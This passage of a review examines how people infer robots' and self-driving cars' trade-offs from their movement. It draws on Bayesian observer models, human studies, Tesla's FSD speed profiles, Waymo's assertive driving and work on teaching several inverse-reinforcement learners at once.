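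In the next experiment, 40 people saw four timings, slow or fast and with or without a pause, and rated each on 7-point scales:

| Rating | Effect of moving faster | Effect of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Competence | No significant effect | Lower |
| Naturalness | No significant effect | Lower |
| Weight of the cup | Lighter | No significant effect |

Pausing had a larger effect than speed on how confident the robot seemed (F = 45.6 against 10.8). The arm took no longer overall when it paused, so people were reacting to the pause itself. Some said the robot seemed to be planning or trying to locate something. Another 40 people rated movements with one or two changes of speed. More changes made the robot seem less confident and less competent, but a single change from fast to slow got the best ratings. Several participants thought the arm was slowing down to hand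 over the object smoothly, so people may accept slowness when they can see a reason for it.

Zhou and colleagues explain the ratings of confidence with a version of inverse planning. The observer assumes that the robot starts with some degree of certainty $\tau_0$, gathers information as it moves, and gathers it better when it moves slowly. It chooses its timing to minimise

$$C = kT + \frac{1}{\tau_f}, \qquad \tau_f = \tau_0 + \sum_i \Delta t_i\,\frac{\tau_{obs}}{1 + r\,|v_i|}$$

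where $T$ is the total time, $k$ is the cost of time and $\tau_f$ is the robot's certainty at the end. Each stretch of the movement lasts $\Delta t_i$ at speed $v_i$. The constant $\tau_{obs}$ is the rate at which a stationary robot gains certainty, and $r$ sets how much speed interferes. A robot that is sure from the start gains little by slowing down, so when the arm slows or stops, the observer infers that it was unsure.

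The model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.86, compared with about 0.3 when Zhou and colleagues fitted it to random numbers. That is encouraging, but they fitted three parameters to only eight averages, and the best value of $r$ was the largest one they tried. They also didn't use the model to generate new movements and test those on people.

A robot can be confident and cautious at once. The open answers suggest that slow, steady movement looks careful, while the ratings show that stopping and starting looks incompetent, so a designer who wants a robot to look cautious should probably make it move slowly and smoothly. However, Zhou and colleagues didn't ask for ratings of caution. They asked about "disposition", meaning how positive or negative the robot seemed, and left a model of it to later work. Slow movement also made the robot seem less confident and the cup seem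 heavier, so an observer can't tell from speed alone whether a slow arm is careful, unsure or carrying something heavy.

### Taking an exaggeration literally

The delivery robot normally crosses a mud tile rather than make a four-action detour, because mud is only as bad for it as three actions. If it takes the detour to show that it dislikes mud, it loses a point. An observer who assumes the robot took the detour only to avoid the mud concludes that mud is at least as bad as four actions. This observer learns that the robot dislikes mud but rules out the true figure of three actions, and will wrongly expect the robot to make every four-action detour around mud.

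A robot that plans with the formula above makes this mistake if its observer model is too simple. Suppose that, in the model, people think mud is either no problem for the robot or as bad as three actions, with even odds and $\beta = 1$. The detour then raises the probability of the right answer, three, to 94%, while crossing lowers it to 43%. But if the observer also considers that mud might be as bad as six actions, the detour leads it to give six a probability of 75% and three only 23%. Crossing gives three a probability of 40%, so it is both better for the robot and clearer to the observer. The merging car has the same weakness, because its passenger considers only two types of car and can't mistake it for an extremely timid one.

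An observer who knows that the robot is signalling can correct for the exaggeration. If the observer knows the robot will sacrifice up to two points to make itself clear, a four-action detour implies only that mud is at least as bad as two actions. That conclusion is correct, but an ordinary two-action detour would have shown the same thing without the robot giving up any points. The observer also needs to know how much the robot will sacrifice. Otherwise, the observer can't tell a robot that hates mud from one that dislikes it mildly and exaggerates a lot.

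People exaggerate when they teach, and Ho and colleagues model how. A person who is showing a task, rather than just doing it, picks trajectories with probability

$$P_{\text{show}}(\xi \mid w) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(w \mid \xi)^{\alpha}$$

where $P_{\text{observe}}$ is the belief of an observer who takes the behaviour at face value. The higher $\alpha$ is, the more reliably the demonstrator picks the clearest trajectory. The formula has no term for the task itself, but the model considers only trajectories of limited length that someone just doing the task might plausibly take, which rules out the ten-minute wait.

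In their first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner who would see their moves did at the same task. For two of the goals, one route was less ambiguous than the other. People who were showing the goal to a partner took the less ambiguous route in 1.82 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the others, although arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway.

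The second experiment is closer to preference legibility. Its 58 participants crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, where each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points. Participants who knew that someone would learn from their behaviour walked on a wider range of safe colours and often looped back. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task. Extra steps carried no penalty, and the two groups earned about the same.

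These conditions favoured exaggeration. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so nobody could overestimate the size of a penalty. The standard IRL program learned better from showing than from doing, but Ho and colleagues had prevented it from giving any colour a positive weight. Without this limit, the program might have misinterpreted someone's looping over safe orange tiles as a liking for orange. The experiments support exaggeration as a way to show which things an agent avoids, but not how strongly it avoids them.

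### The driving people want and the driving they recognise

Cars show caution or aggressiveness mostly through their speed and the gaps they leave. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) combined such features into a score for defensiveness, including the distance to the car ahead, that distance divided by speed, the point at which the driver starts to brake before a junction, and the speed in a turn. The study then tested whether people want a car that drives as they do.

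Basu and colleagues had fifteen students drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through parts of the same route in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers did not tell them that one style was their own. They also changed the scenery and smoothed out the jitter from the simulator's steering, because people in the pilot study had recognised their own driving by such quirks. After each part of the route, the students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own.

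On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012). But in each part of the route, at least 80% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, and the defensiveness of the preferred style was strongly correlated with that of the style they believed was closest (0.86). Depending on the part of the route, between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own style, and the correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their real one was only 0.40. One participant, while riding in a replay of their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

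The sample is only 15 people, and the main test treats their roughly 60 comparisons as independent, so the p-value is probably too low. The preference for defensive driving was significant in only two of the four parts of the route. In another part, participants drove so defensively that they preferred a style more aggressive than their own. The simulator didn't move, which may have made speeds harder to feel. Later findings are partly consistent with the study's. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), most people in a simulator preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, but they had trouble telling the styles apart. *MAVERIC* (2023) found that preferences depend on people's own driving, their personality and how similar to themselves they think the car is.

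For legibility, passengers' mistakes in identifying driving styles matter more than their preferences. A passenger who thinks "this car drives like me" will predict what it does by asking what they would do, and may be wrong about that too. If people can't recognise their own driving from the passenger seat, a car is unlikely to convey its trade-offs through small differences in following distance.

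### Tesla's named profiles

Tesla gives its drivers a label instead. In October 2025 it added two speed profiles, Sloth and Mad Max, to its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. A human has to watch the road throughout. Tesla's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, now lists five profiles, with Sloth as the default:

| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Below the speed limit |
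| Chill | In slower lanes, with very few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, matching the traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with still more lane changes |

Besides the change of names, the chosen profile now had a stronger influence on the car's behaviour, and more assertive profiles had higher maximum speeds, according to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.16*. The car's speed now depended on the profile and the surrounding traffic as well as the speed limit. According to the notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the driver is responsible for the car's speed, which may differ from the limit.

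The profiles' names show their order, which helps a driver choose one, but they are much less useful for predicting what the car will do. A driver can't learn from the descriptions how small a gap the car will accept in Hurry, or how it weighs saving a few seconds against braking hard. Tesla warns drivers never to assume that they know whether the car will stop or continue at a junction, because its behaviour may appear inconsistent. The label also appears on a screen inside the car, so a cyclist who is used to a neighbour's Tesla in Chill cannot tell that the next one is in Mad Max.

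Tesla and its regulator reacted differently to Mad Max. Shepardson (2025) reports in Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* that Tesla shared a user's post that praised the mode for weaving through traffic quickly but smoothly and recommended it to people who were running late. Other drivers wrote that it could exceed speed limits. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for information and stressed that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying the law. Drivers don't always agree. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* takes its title from the excuse of a driver accused of speeding.

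NHTSA was already investigating FSD, in about 2.9 million cars, for breaking traffic laws. It had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. But it opened the investigation on 7 October, more than a week before drivers began to receive Mad Max, so the reports can't be used to judge whether the new profile is more dangerous. Tesla doesn't offer the same choice everywhere. When FSD version 14 reached Australia in June 2026, a reviewer for The Driven found it smoother and more relaxing than the previous version, and listed every profile except Mad Max.

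Complaints about speed continued in 2026. A Belgian road safety group tested FSD around Brussels and found that it exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists illegally (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*). In October, NHTSA was reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's fleet of about 1,000 robotaxis of speeding in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

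### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, changed how its cars drive without giving passengers a label for the change. Fortune (2015) reported that Google, where the project began, was already designing its cars to drive more like humans, but Waymo's cars remained very polite for years. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley explains that if a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other car go first. Now a Waymo that gets there first is more likely to take its turn.

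In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Waymo's Chris Ludwick said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. The law forbids both crossing a double yellow line and obstructing traffic, and Waymo's cars now cross the line to get round the truck, as a human driver would.

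His colleague David Margines makes an argument about legibility. In SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), he says that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers. This is plausible for someone who has never met a Waymo and expects it to drive like everyone else. But people in San Francisco had spent years learning that Waymos give way, and a software update made that knowledge out of date overnight. The people Bindley interviewed noticed:

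- **A passenger.** Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them for trips downtown because they got stuck. She now thinks they handle as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass alarmingly close to other cars.
- **A pedestrian.** Marc Schreiber was on a crossing when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. It caught him off guard, and he guessed correctly that Waymo had made the cars more aggressive.
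- **Another driver.** Sophia Yen watched two Waymos change lanes at the same time in a tunnel and compared them to an aggressive New York taxi driver.
- **The police.** Officers in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. They couldn't issue a ticket, because Californian law at the time required a driver to give it to.

A journalist selected these few quotes, so they don't show how common each reaction is. Schreiber's guess is still a good example of preference inference, because a single surprising movement led him to revise a long-held belief, and he attributed the movement to a change in the car's trade-offs rather than a malfunction. The assertiveness doesn't mean that the cars are dangerous. Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers do, although that figure covers the cars' overall record and doesn't isolate the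 effect of the new style.

Aggressive-looking behaviour can also come from a failure to understand the situation. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after a series of incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a moving police roadblock. The officers could easily have taken this for extreme impatience. But when Waymo recalled its cars later that month, it cited problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions under manual control (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). If the car didn't recognise the roadblock, making it more cautious about traffic would not have stopped it.

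## Why do different observers infer different preferences from the same behaviour?

When a self-driving car brakes hard to let another vehicle merge, one passenger may conclude that the car is cautious and another that its software is bad. They disagree because they made different assumptions about what the car was trying to do or what else it could have done.

Two people can infer different preferences from the same behaviour because they can be wrong about the agent in different ways. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning around people, separates the model a robot plans with from the model a person has of the robot. Both contain facts about the world, available actions, a starting situation, a goal and the cost of each action, and a person can be wrong about any of these. Some work on legible planning doesn't allow for such errors. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility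 with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) points out that two earlier planners gave the agent and the observer the same description of the task.

### Four people and one detour

Suppose four people watch the delivery robot go two actions out of its way to avoid one mud tile. Each of them considers three possibilities, that a mud tile is as bad for the robot as 1, 3 or 10 actions. The true figure is 3. If mud is as bad as $c$ actions, an observer expects the detour with probability

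$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-b(c-2))}$$

Here $b$ is how reliably the observer thinks the robot acts on its preferences, like $\beta$ in the earlier examples. At $b = 0$, the observer thinks the robot chooses at random.

- **Ana** gives the three possibilities equal odds and sets $b$ at 1.
- **Ben** also sets $b$ at 1, but he expects robots to hate mud. His priors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.
- **Cleo** starts with equal odds but thinks the robot is erratic, with $b$ at 0.1.
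- **Dan** starts with equal odds but thinks the robot's wheels can't cross mud at all.

Ana gives the detour a probability of 0.27 if mud is as bad as one action, 0.73 if it is as bad as three and nearly 1 if it is as bad as ten. Applying Bayes' rule to each person's priors and detour probabilities gives the beliefs in the table. The last column shows the probability each person gives to a detour on a new map, where avoiding the mud takes four extra actions.

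| Observer | Mud is as bad as 1 action | 3 actions | 10 actions | Expects the four-action detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 13% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Ben | 3% | 17% | 80% | 85% |
| Cleo | 28% | 31% | 41% | 53% |
| Dan | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

If the robot's mistakes follow the formula with $b = 1$, it makes the four-action detour only 27% of the time, so all four people expect it too often. Dan is the most confident and the furthest off, although he has learned nothing about the robot's preferences. He thought the detour was the only possible route, so he would have expected it whatever the robot's preference about mud. Seeing the detour made Ben and Cleo slightly less sure of the true figure, because a robot that hates mud would have been even more likely to take it.

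Now suppose they watch the robot drive through the mud on the new map. Ana's confidence in the true figure rises to 67% and Ben's to 80%, so Ben's unusual prior no longer misleads him much. Cleo is still nearly undecided, at 35%, because she thinks an erratic robot might do anything. Dan has seen something he thought impossible and has to give up his assumption about the wheels. More evidence therefore resolves some disagreements much faster than others.

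### Expectations from earlier experience

Ben's prior might come from other robots he has seen, or from how he feels about mud. Experiments rarely show how much such expectations matter, because researchers try to remove them. Lee and colleagues disguised the mud to do this. Lage and colleagues ran simulations on Pac-Man but left the game out of their study with people, because participants were likely to have more preconceptions about it.

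Better evidence comes from an experiment about reliability rather than trade-offs. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, they bet $2 on either the robot or a coin flip and rated their confidence, which gave a score from −5 (sure of the coin) to 5 (sure of the robot). In the first video, some participants saw the robot fail and others saw it succeed. Everyone then watched it succeed twice.

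After these two successes, people who had first seen the robot fail gave it an average score of 3.88, and the rest gave it 4.58. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 5.34), though Violette and colleagues had not planned this comparison. The same two successes left people with different beliefs because they had started with different expectations. The first video had moved the two groups' scores apart by 2.76 points, so the successes also narrowed the gap.

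### Aims that the agent doesn't have

People can also disagree about which features matter. Suppose a bicycle is parked next to the mud tile. Someone who thinks the robot avoids bicycles has two explanations for the detour, and will be less sure than Ana that the robot avoids mud. If the next map has a bicycle but no mud, that person will expect a detour and Ana won't.

In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), some observers described an agent as wanting to reach an exit as safely as possible, although nothing in its reward function referred to safety. The agent was learning by trial and error to cross a frozen lake with holes in it. Interviewers asked nine people, five of them students with some knowledge of reinforcement learning, to explain what was going on in the agent's "brain" and why it did what it did as they watched.

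An observer can easily mistake an agent that values only reaching the exit for one that values safety, because both avoid the holes in the lake. The first agent learns to avoid them because falling in would stop it from reaching the exit. The two would behave differently if the danger were to somebody else, since the first agent would ignore any risk that didn't stop it from reaching the exit. Similarly, someone who sees that a delivery robot never drives off the kerb might credit it with a general concern for safety and expect it to be just as careful around toddlers.

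Hilpert and colleagues then ran a larger online study, in which 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots. One cleaned a room, and the other was an arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table towards a patient. This time, a briefing explained the robots' objectives and rewards beforehand. The arm's reward depended only on its distance from the target and on delivery, but one answer was that it wanted to "safely place it across the table for the patient". Participants also thought the robots wanted to map the room or find out how far an arm could reach. When observers don't fully know an agent's aims, they seem to assume it cares about what a person doing the same job would care about.

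The study is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens. Only 23 of the 264 statements in the interviews were about the agent's goals, so few can have been about safety. The question about a brain and the human-like figure on the screen both encouraged people to treat the agent as a person. The online study used a plain robot icon and more neutral questions, but its tasks, such as protecting furniture and helping a patient, also suggested human concerns. People do add features without such prompts, as some of Lage and colleagues' participants did on the coloured grid.

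### What else the agent could have done

Dan's mistake has a name in research on machines that learn from people. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, call it choice set misspecification: the observer is wrong about the options among which the agent chose. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packets. Their robot observes a human, but the mathematics is the same when a human observes a robot:

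$$P(w \mid \xi) \propto P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi;w))}{\sum_{\xi'\in\Omega}\exp(\beta R(\xi';w))}$$

The set $\Omega$ contains every trajectory that the observer thinks the agent could have taken. For Dan it contains only the detour, so the fraction is 1 whatever the weights are, and his beliefs don't change.

An observer who thinks the robot had an option that didn't exist can end up with less accurate beliefs than she started with. Suppose the robot dislikes mud but crosses a mud tile because a locked gate blocks an equally short, clean path. Eva can't see the lock. She starts out 90% sure that the robot dislikes mud by three actions, and gives a 10% chance that it likes mud by the same amount. With $\beta = 1$, she expects a robot that dislikes mud to choose it over the clean path only 5% of the time, and a robot that likes mud to do so 95% of the time. After one crossing, she is 69%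 sure that the robot likes mud.

Freedman and colleagues looked for the same effect in simulations on four grids with lava, comparing an observer that knew the real options with one that had the wrong set. The error usually did no harm, and the median regret was zero for every type of mistake they tried. Regret was highest when the observer assumed that the best trajectory was available when it wasn't, and also overlooked some that were. It could then be ten times the maximum reached when the observer made only one of these mistakes. Observers that only assumed too few options tended to become overconfident about the weights, whereas Dan learns too little, so the effect depends on which options are missing.

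People who watch robots do disagree about whether a failure reflects what the robot can do or what it wants. In one of Violette and colleagues' videos, the arm picked up a marker pen and put it in a mug instead of throwing away the bottle. Some participants took this for disobedience rather than inability. Across all the videos, 29% of participants misjudged whether the arm had physical difficulty moving the bottle, mostly by seeing such difficulty when it had in fact frozen or picked up the wrong object. (A person was controlling the arm by remote control throughout, which nobody told the participants.)

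Passengers often can't tell which options a self-driving car's software allows. If the car stays behind a lorry because its top speed is fixed, a passenger who doesn't know about the limit may think the car is timid.

### How often the agent makes mistakes

Cleo and Ana differ only in how reliable they think the robot is, but a robot's reliability is hard to separate from its preferences. The formula for the two-action detour depends on $b(c-2)$, so different pairs of $b$ and $c$ can give the same behaviour. A reliable robot with $b = 1$, for which mud is as bad as 3 actions ($c = 3$), takes the detour 73% of the time. So does an erratic robot with $b = 0.125$, for which mud is as bad as 10 actions ($c = 10$). Someone who saw only that map could not tell the two robots apart, however long they watched. The robots do behave differently on the map with the four-action detour, where the first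 goes round the mud 27% of the time and the second 68%.

An observer who saw the robot on both maps could tell which it is. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) describes a robot that watches people and estimates their preferences and reliability together, treating $\beta$ as a measure of their expertise. But a pedestrian who sees a delivery robot only once has to assume a value for $\beta$.

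A single number for reliability also hides differences between kinds of mistake. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of observers who allow for three kinds. An agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, plan badly because it doesn't look far enough ahead, or take an action it didn't intend. When people were asked to infer goals in a puzzle with gems behind locked doors and in a block-stacking task, this model explained their answers better than the alternatives did.

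Two people can therefore agree that the robot often goes wrong and still read its detour differently. Someone who expects the robot to move in ways it didn't intend can explain one wrong turn that way, but can hardly explain a whole route around the mud, and so will conclude that the robot avoids mud. Someone who expects the robot to plan poorly may think it failed to find the shorter route.

Drivers can interpret an automated car's behaviour as showing either a preference or indecision. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant described the automated cars at a merge as "aggressive, reckless", while another thought that the automated car didn't know whether it wanted to accelerate or stop. However, the automated cars reacted to the people around them, so these two drivers may have seen different behaviour.

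### Where the observer stands

Before people can interpret a movement, they have to see it. A robot arm that swings to the right to show which bottle it is reaching for is clear from above and ambiguous from the side, as Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa showed in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016). Earlier methods for goal legibility assumed an observer who sees the whole movement exactly as it is. Their method instead applies the observer's idea of efficiency to the image the observer sees:

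$$\bar{C}(\xi) = C(T(\xi))$$

$T$ projects the trajectory onto a flat image, as a camera would, and the cost $\bar{C}$ replaces $C$ in the formula for legibility.

In the earlier example of a hand reaching for one of two objects, the observer's confidence depends on the viewing angle. When the observer watches from above, a swing out to the right raises their confidence in the right-hand object to 80%. From the side, at table height, they can't see the sideways movement and one object is behind the other, so their confidence stays at 50%. If they look down from the side at a slight angle, the further object appears higher, so the robot should exaggerate its movement upwards rather than sideways.

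Objects that block the observer's view cause a similar problem. When the robot disappears behind something, the observer knows only where it was last visible and how long ago. Exaggerating the robot's motion has no effect while nobody can see it, so the method sends the robot straight ahead there and exaggerates its motion where it is visible. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this with a screened-off area with a small window. Among the 94 people whose answers they kept, a path that passed the window made the goal clearer than one that missed it (p = 0.010).

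Two experiments tested the effect of viewing angle, first with a moving point and then with a simulated robot arm. The point's path was clearer when it was designed for the side view (p = 0.040), but several people thought the point was changing its goal when it dropped near the end. The arm experiment collected 278 responses from two angles. People named the right goal 44% of the time when the arm's movement accounted for their viewpoint and 20% when it did not.

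That is a large improvement, but if participants had only two bottles to choose from, as in the paper's illustrations, they would have been right half the time by guessing. The first movement would then have misled them, and the second would have given them no useful information. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that changing the arm's motion may not be enough for some viewpoints, and suggest using the robot's head and body as well.

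The same reasoning should apply to preferences, though these experiments tested only goals. From a low angle, a person may not see the mud and will have to explain the detour some other way. People can also see different things from the same angle. In another of Violette and colleagues' videos, the arm threw away a reusable thermos and left the bottle on the table. About 42% of the participants who watched it said the robot had put the bottle in the bin.

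Telling people what the agent prefers doesn't avoid this problem. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths used a teaching game to test what happens when a teacher and a learner perceive different things. The mismatch harmed verbal explanations more than demonstrations, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances. Trade-offs are a matter of degree, so demonstrations may fail to convey them.

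### How the observer reasons

People who agree on everything discussed so far can still predict the robot's behaviour in different ways. Someone who predicts by imitation sees the robot go round one mud tile and expects it to go round the next. This person makes the same prediction as Dan, but without any belief about the robot's wheels. Lage and colleagues found that people use both imitation and inference.

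Narayan collected the most detailed record of how people reason about a robot's preferences. Two coders sorted 363 written explanations by 25 people who had watched two grid robots. The coders agreed on 78% of the explanations that both read, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.63). One participant, who reasoned about rewards, wrote that fetching a green shape would add too much distance to be worth it, while another, who imitated the demonstration, wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously."

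The 15 people who reasoned mainly about rewards did better than most of the others on both the immediate and the later test. But Narayan compared them with groups of four people or fewer and reports no significance test. The one person whose reasoning fitted no category did about as well as those who reasoned about rewards. Narayan notes that people who naturally think in terms of rewards may simply be better at this kind of task. Sorting people by their most frequent type of explanation also hides any switching between methods.

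Wrong examples did not help significantly in this study, but its 39 participants were split into groups of only 14, 13 and 12. Narayan estimates that a study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40, to detect an effect. In a pilot, people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If that is typical, people with a wrong idea of an agent may feel they learn most from behaviour that fits that idea.

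Observers who do reason about an agent's plans may differ in how many plans they consider. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, showed 47 adults in Japan an agent that was collecting coloured parts to build something. Participants saw part of its path and rated how likely it was to be building each of four products. A perfect reasoner would check every combination of parts the agent could collect, and would rule out a product if the agent could have collected its parts by a much shorter path, but people may not notice the shorter path.

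In Nakahashi and Yamada's study, a model that favours easily predicted plans correlated with participants' average ratings at 0.916, compared with 0.765 for a model that weighs every plan. The second model did worse when the agent had more parts left to collect, and therefore more possible routes. But it matched a few participants better than the first model did. When the strength of the bias towards easily predicted plans was fitted to each person separately, the first model's average correlation with individuals' ratings was 0.738, compared with 0.513 for the second.

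These figures probably overstate how much people differ. Nakahashi and Yamada chose the best of 11 settings for each person after seeing that person's 36 ratings, so some of the improvement comes from fitting noise. They also designed the nine tasks so that the two models would disagree. Their participants inferred goals rather than trade-offs, but a missed route could affect judgements about trade-offs in the same way. If the robot crosses mud, an observer who overlooks a clean route only one or two actions longer learns much less about how little the robot minds mud.

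### Culture, driving style and familiarity with robots

A person's background could affect any of these assumptions, but there is very little evidence that it changes the preferences they infer, and the evidence on culture is the weakest. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (2022) describes a common hypothesis that, because of animist traditions, people in Japan and Korea attribute more of a mental life to robots than people in Germany and the United States do. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (2024) calls the role of culture "elusive" and treats its influence on how people explain robots' behaviour as plausible speculation. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023) had only Japanese participants and lists culture and earlier experience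 with robots as possible influences still to be studied.

For *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024) had 30 people in Spain and Australia cross a virtual road in front of automated cars with different driving styles. Participants tended to step out with the pedestrians around them, even though reckless companions made them less confident. When someone steps into the road depends on how much risk they accept and what the people next to them do, as well as on what they believe about the car, so the timing can't show whether Spaniards and Australians inferred different preferences from the cars' behaviour.

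More general traits have not explained much either. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), 106 people looked at photographs of a humanoid robot and moved a slider between a mental and a mechanical description of what it was doing. Their answers did not correlate with education or other sociodemographic characteristics. However, how people describe a robot is only loosely related to the trade-offs they think it makes.

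Observers' own driving style is a better-supported explanation, though the evidence is indirect. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* reports that different types of driver perceived the same automated styles differently. One explanation is that people judge a car against their own driving, so a fast driver might see a gap as timid when a careful driver would see it as normal. But Basu and colleagues found that people are poor judges of their own driving, and only one of their 15 drivers considered himself conservative. People may therefore be judging a car against how they think they drive.

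Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, used a questionnaire to choose 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers. The drivers watched simulator videos of traffic from the driver's seat, knowing which cars were automated. Aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious following automated cars than human-driven ones, and more often wanted to do something other than follow, such as overtake. Aggressive drivers were also more likely to take advantage of automated cars. Defensive drivers reacted similarly to both types of car.

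Ma and Zhang programmed the automated cars to make more defensive decisions, so all three groups may have noticed that these cars give way. The aggressive drivers might just have been more willing to take advantage of that. Ma and Zhang recorded people's feelings and intentions but didn't ask them to predict what the cars would do, so the results can't distinguish differences in belief from differences in how people respond to the same belief.

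Familiarity with robots must matter in some cases. A San Franciscan who has spent years watching Waymos give way starts with different expectations from a tourist. But in interviews with only nine people, Hilpert and colleagues found no difference between those with and without a background in reinforcement learning. Knowing how such agents learn is also different from having watched a particular one for years.

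## Can one demonstration serve several observers?

A designer teaching one passenger can pick demonstrations to suit what that passenger believes. When several observers start from different assumptions, a demonstration that corrects one person's mistake may teach another person nothing and mislead someone else.

### Learners who disagree about what actions do

*Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) studies this problem for programs that learn by IRL. Each program has its own model of the world, which gives the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. It receives a demonstration $D$, a list of situations with the best action in each. From this it infers a reward function $r(D)$, then works out the best policy for that reward function in its own model.

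Their theorem says that for any demonstration that leaves out at least one situation, there are two learners, A and B, who derive different policies from it:

$$\pi_A^*(r_A(D)) \neq \pi_B^*(r_B(D))$$

Here $\pi_A^*(r)$ is the policy that learner A considers best under the reward function $r$.

The proof constructs two such learners. Suppose the demonstration leaves out situation $s_0$. In every situation it does show, both learners assume the demonstrated action leads to $s_0$ and all other actions lead to another situation, $s_1$, so both conclude that $s_0$ is better than $s_1$. They disagree only about what happens in $s_0$. Learner A assumes action $a_0$ keeps the agent there, learner B assumes $a_1$ does, and each assumes anything else leads to $s_1$. So in $s_0$, A picks $a_0$ and B picks $a_1$.

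This result shows only that some pair of learners will disagree, not that any particular pair will. The learners in the proof also infer the same reward function and disagree only about how to obtain the reward. Still, if they were predicting a robot's next action, at least one of them would be wrong.

Lopes and Melo also give a condition under which, they argue, no common demonstration can work. If $r^*$ is the true reward function and

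$$\pi_A^*(r^*) \neq \pi_B^*(r^*),$$

then A and B need different demonstrations. In other words, one demonstration can't teach two learners who ought to act differently.

Their example has five situations. In situation 1, action $b$ leads to situation 3, which pays 1 point per step for ever, and action $a$ leads to situation 2. From there, $b$ leads to situation 5, which pays 2 points per step for ever, and $a$ leads to situation 4, which pays nothing. Learner A assumes that every action works. Learner B assumes that action $a$ in situation 1 works only with probability $p$ and otherwise has no effect. With a discount factor $\gamma$, B values its two options in situation 1 at

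$$\text{action } a:\ \frac{2\gamma^2 p}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-p))} \qquad\quad \text{action } b:\ \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Action $a$ is better than $b$ if the probability $p$ that $a$ works is greater than $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 11% when $\gamma = 0.9$. Learner A values $a$ at 16.2 points and $b$ at 9, so it chooses $a$. If learner B assumes that $a$ works only 5% of the time, it values $a$ at 5.6 points and chooses $b$.

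The 2019 paper gives a different threshold, $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma(2\gamma-1))$, because it calculates the value of action $b$ as if the learner were already in situation 3. This threshold contradicts the paper's statement that learner A, for whom $p = 1$, prefers $a$ whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the threshold would be a probability of 333%. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2021) gives the correct formula.

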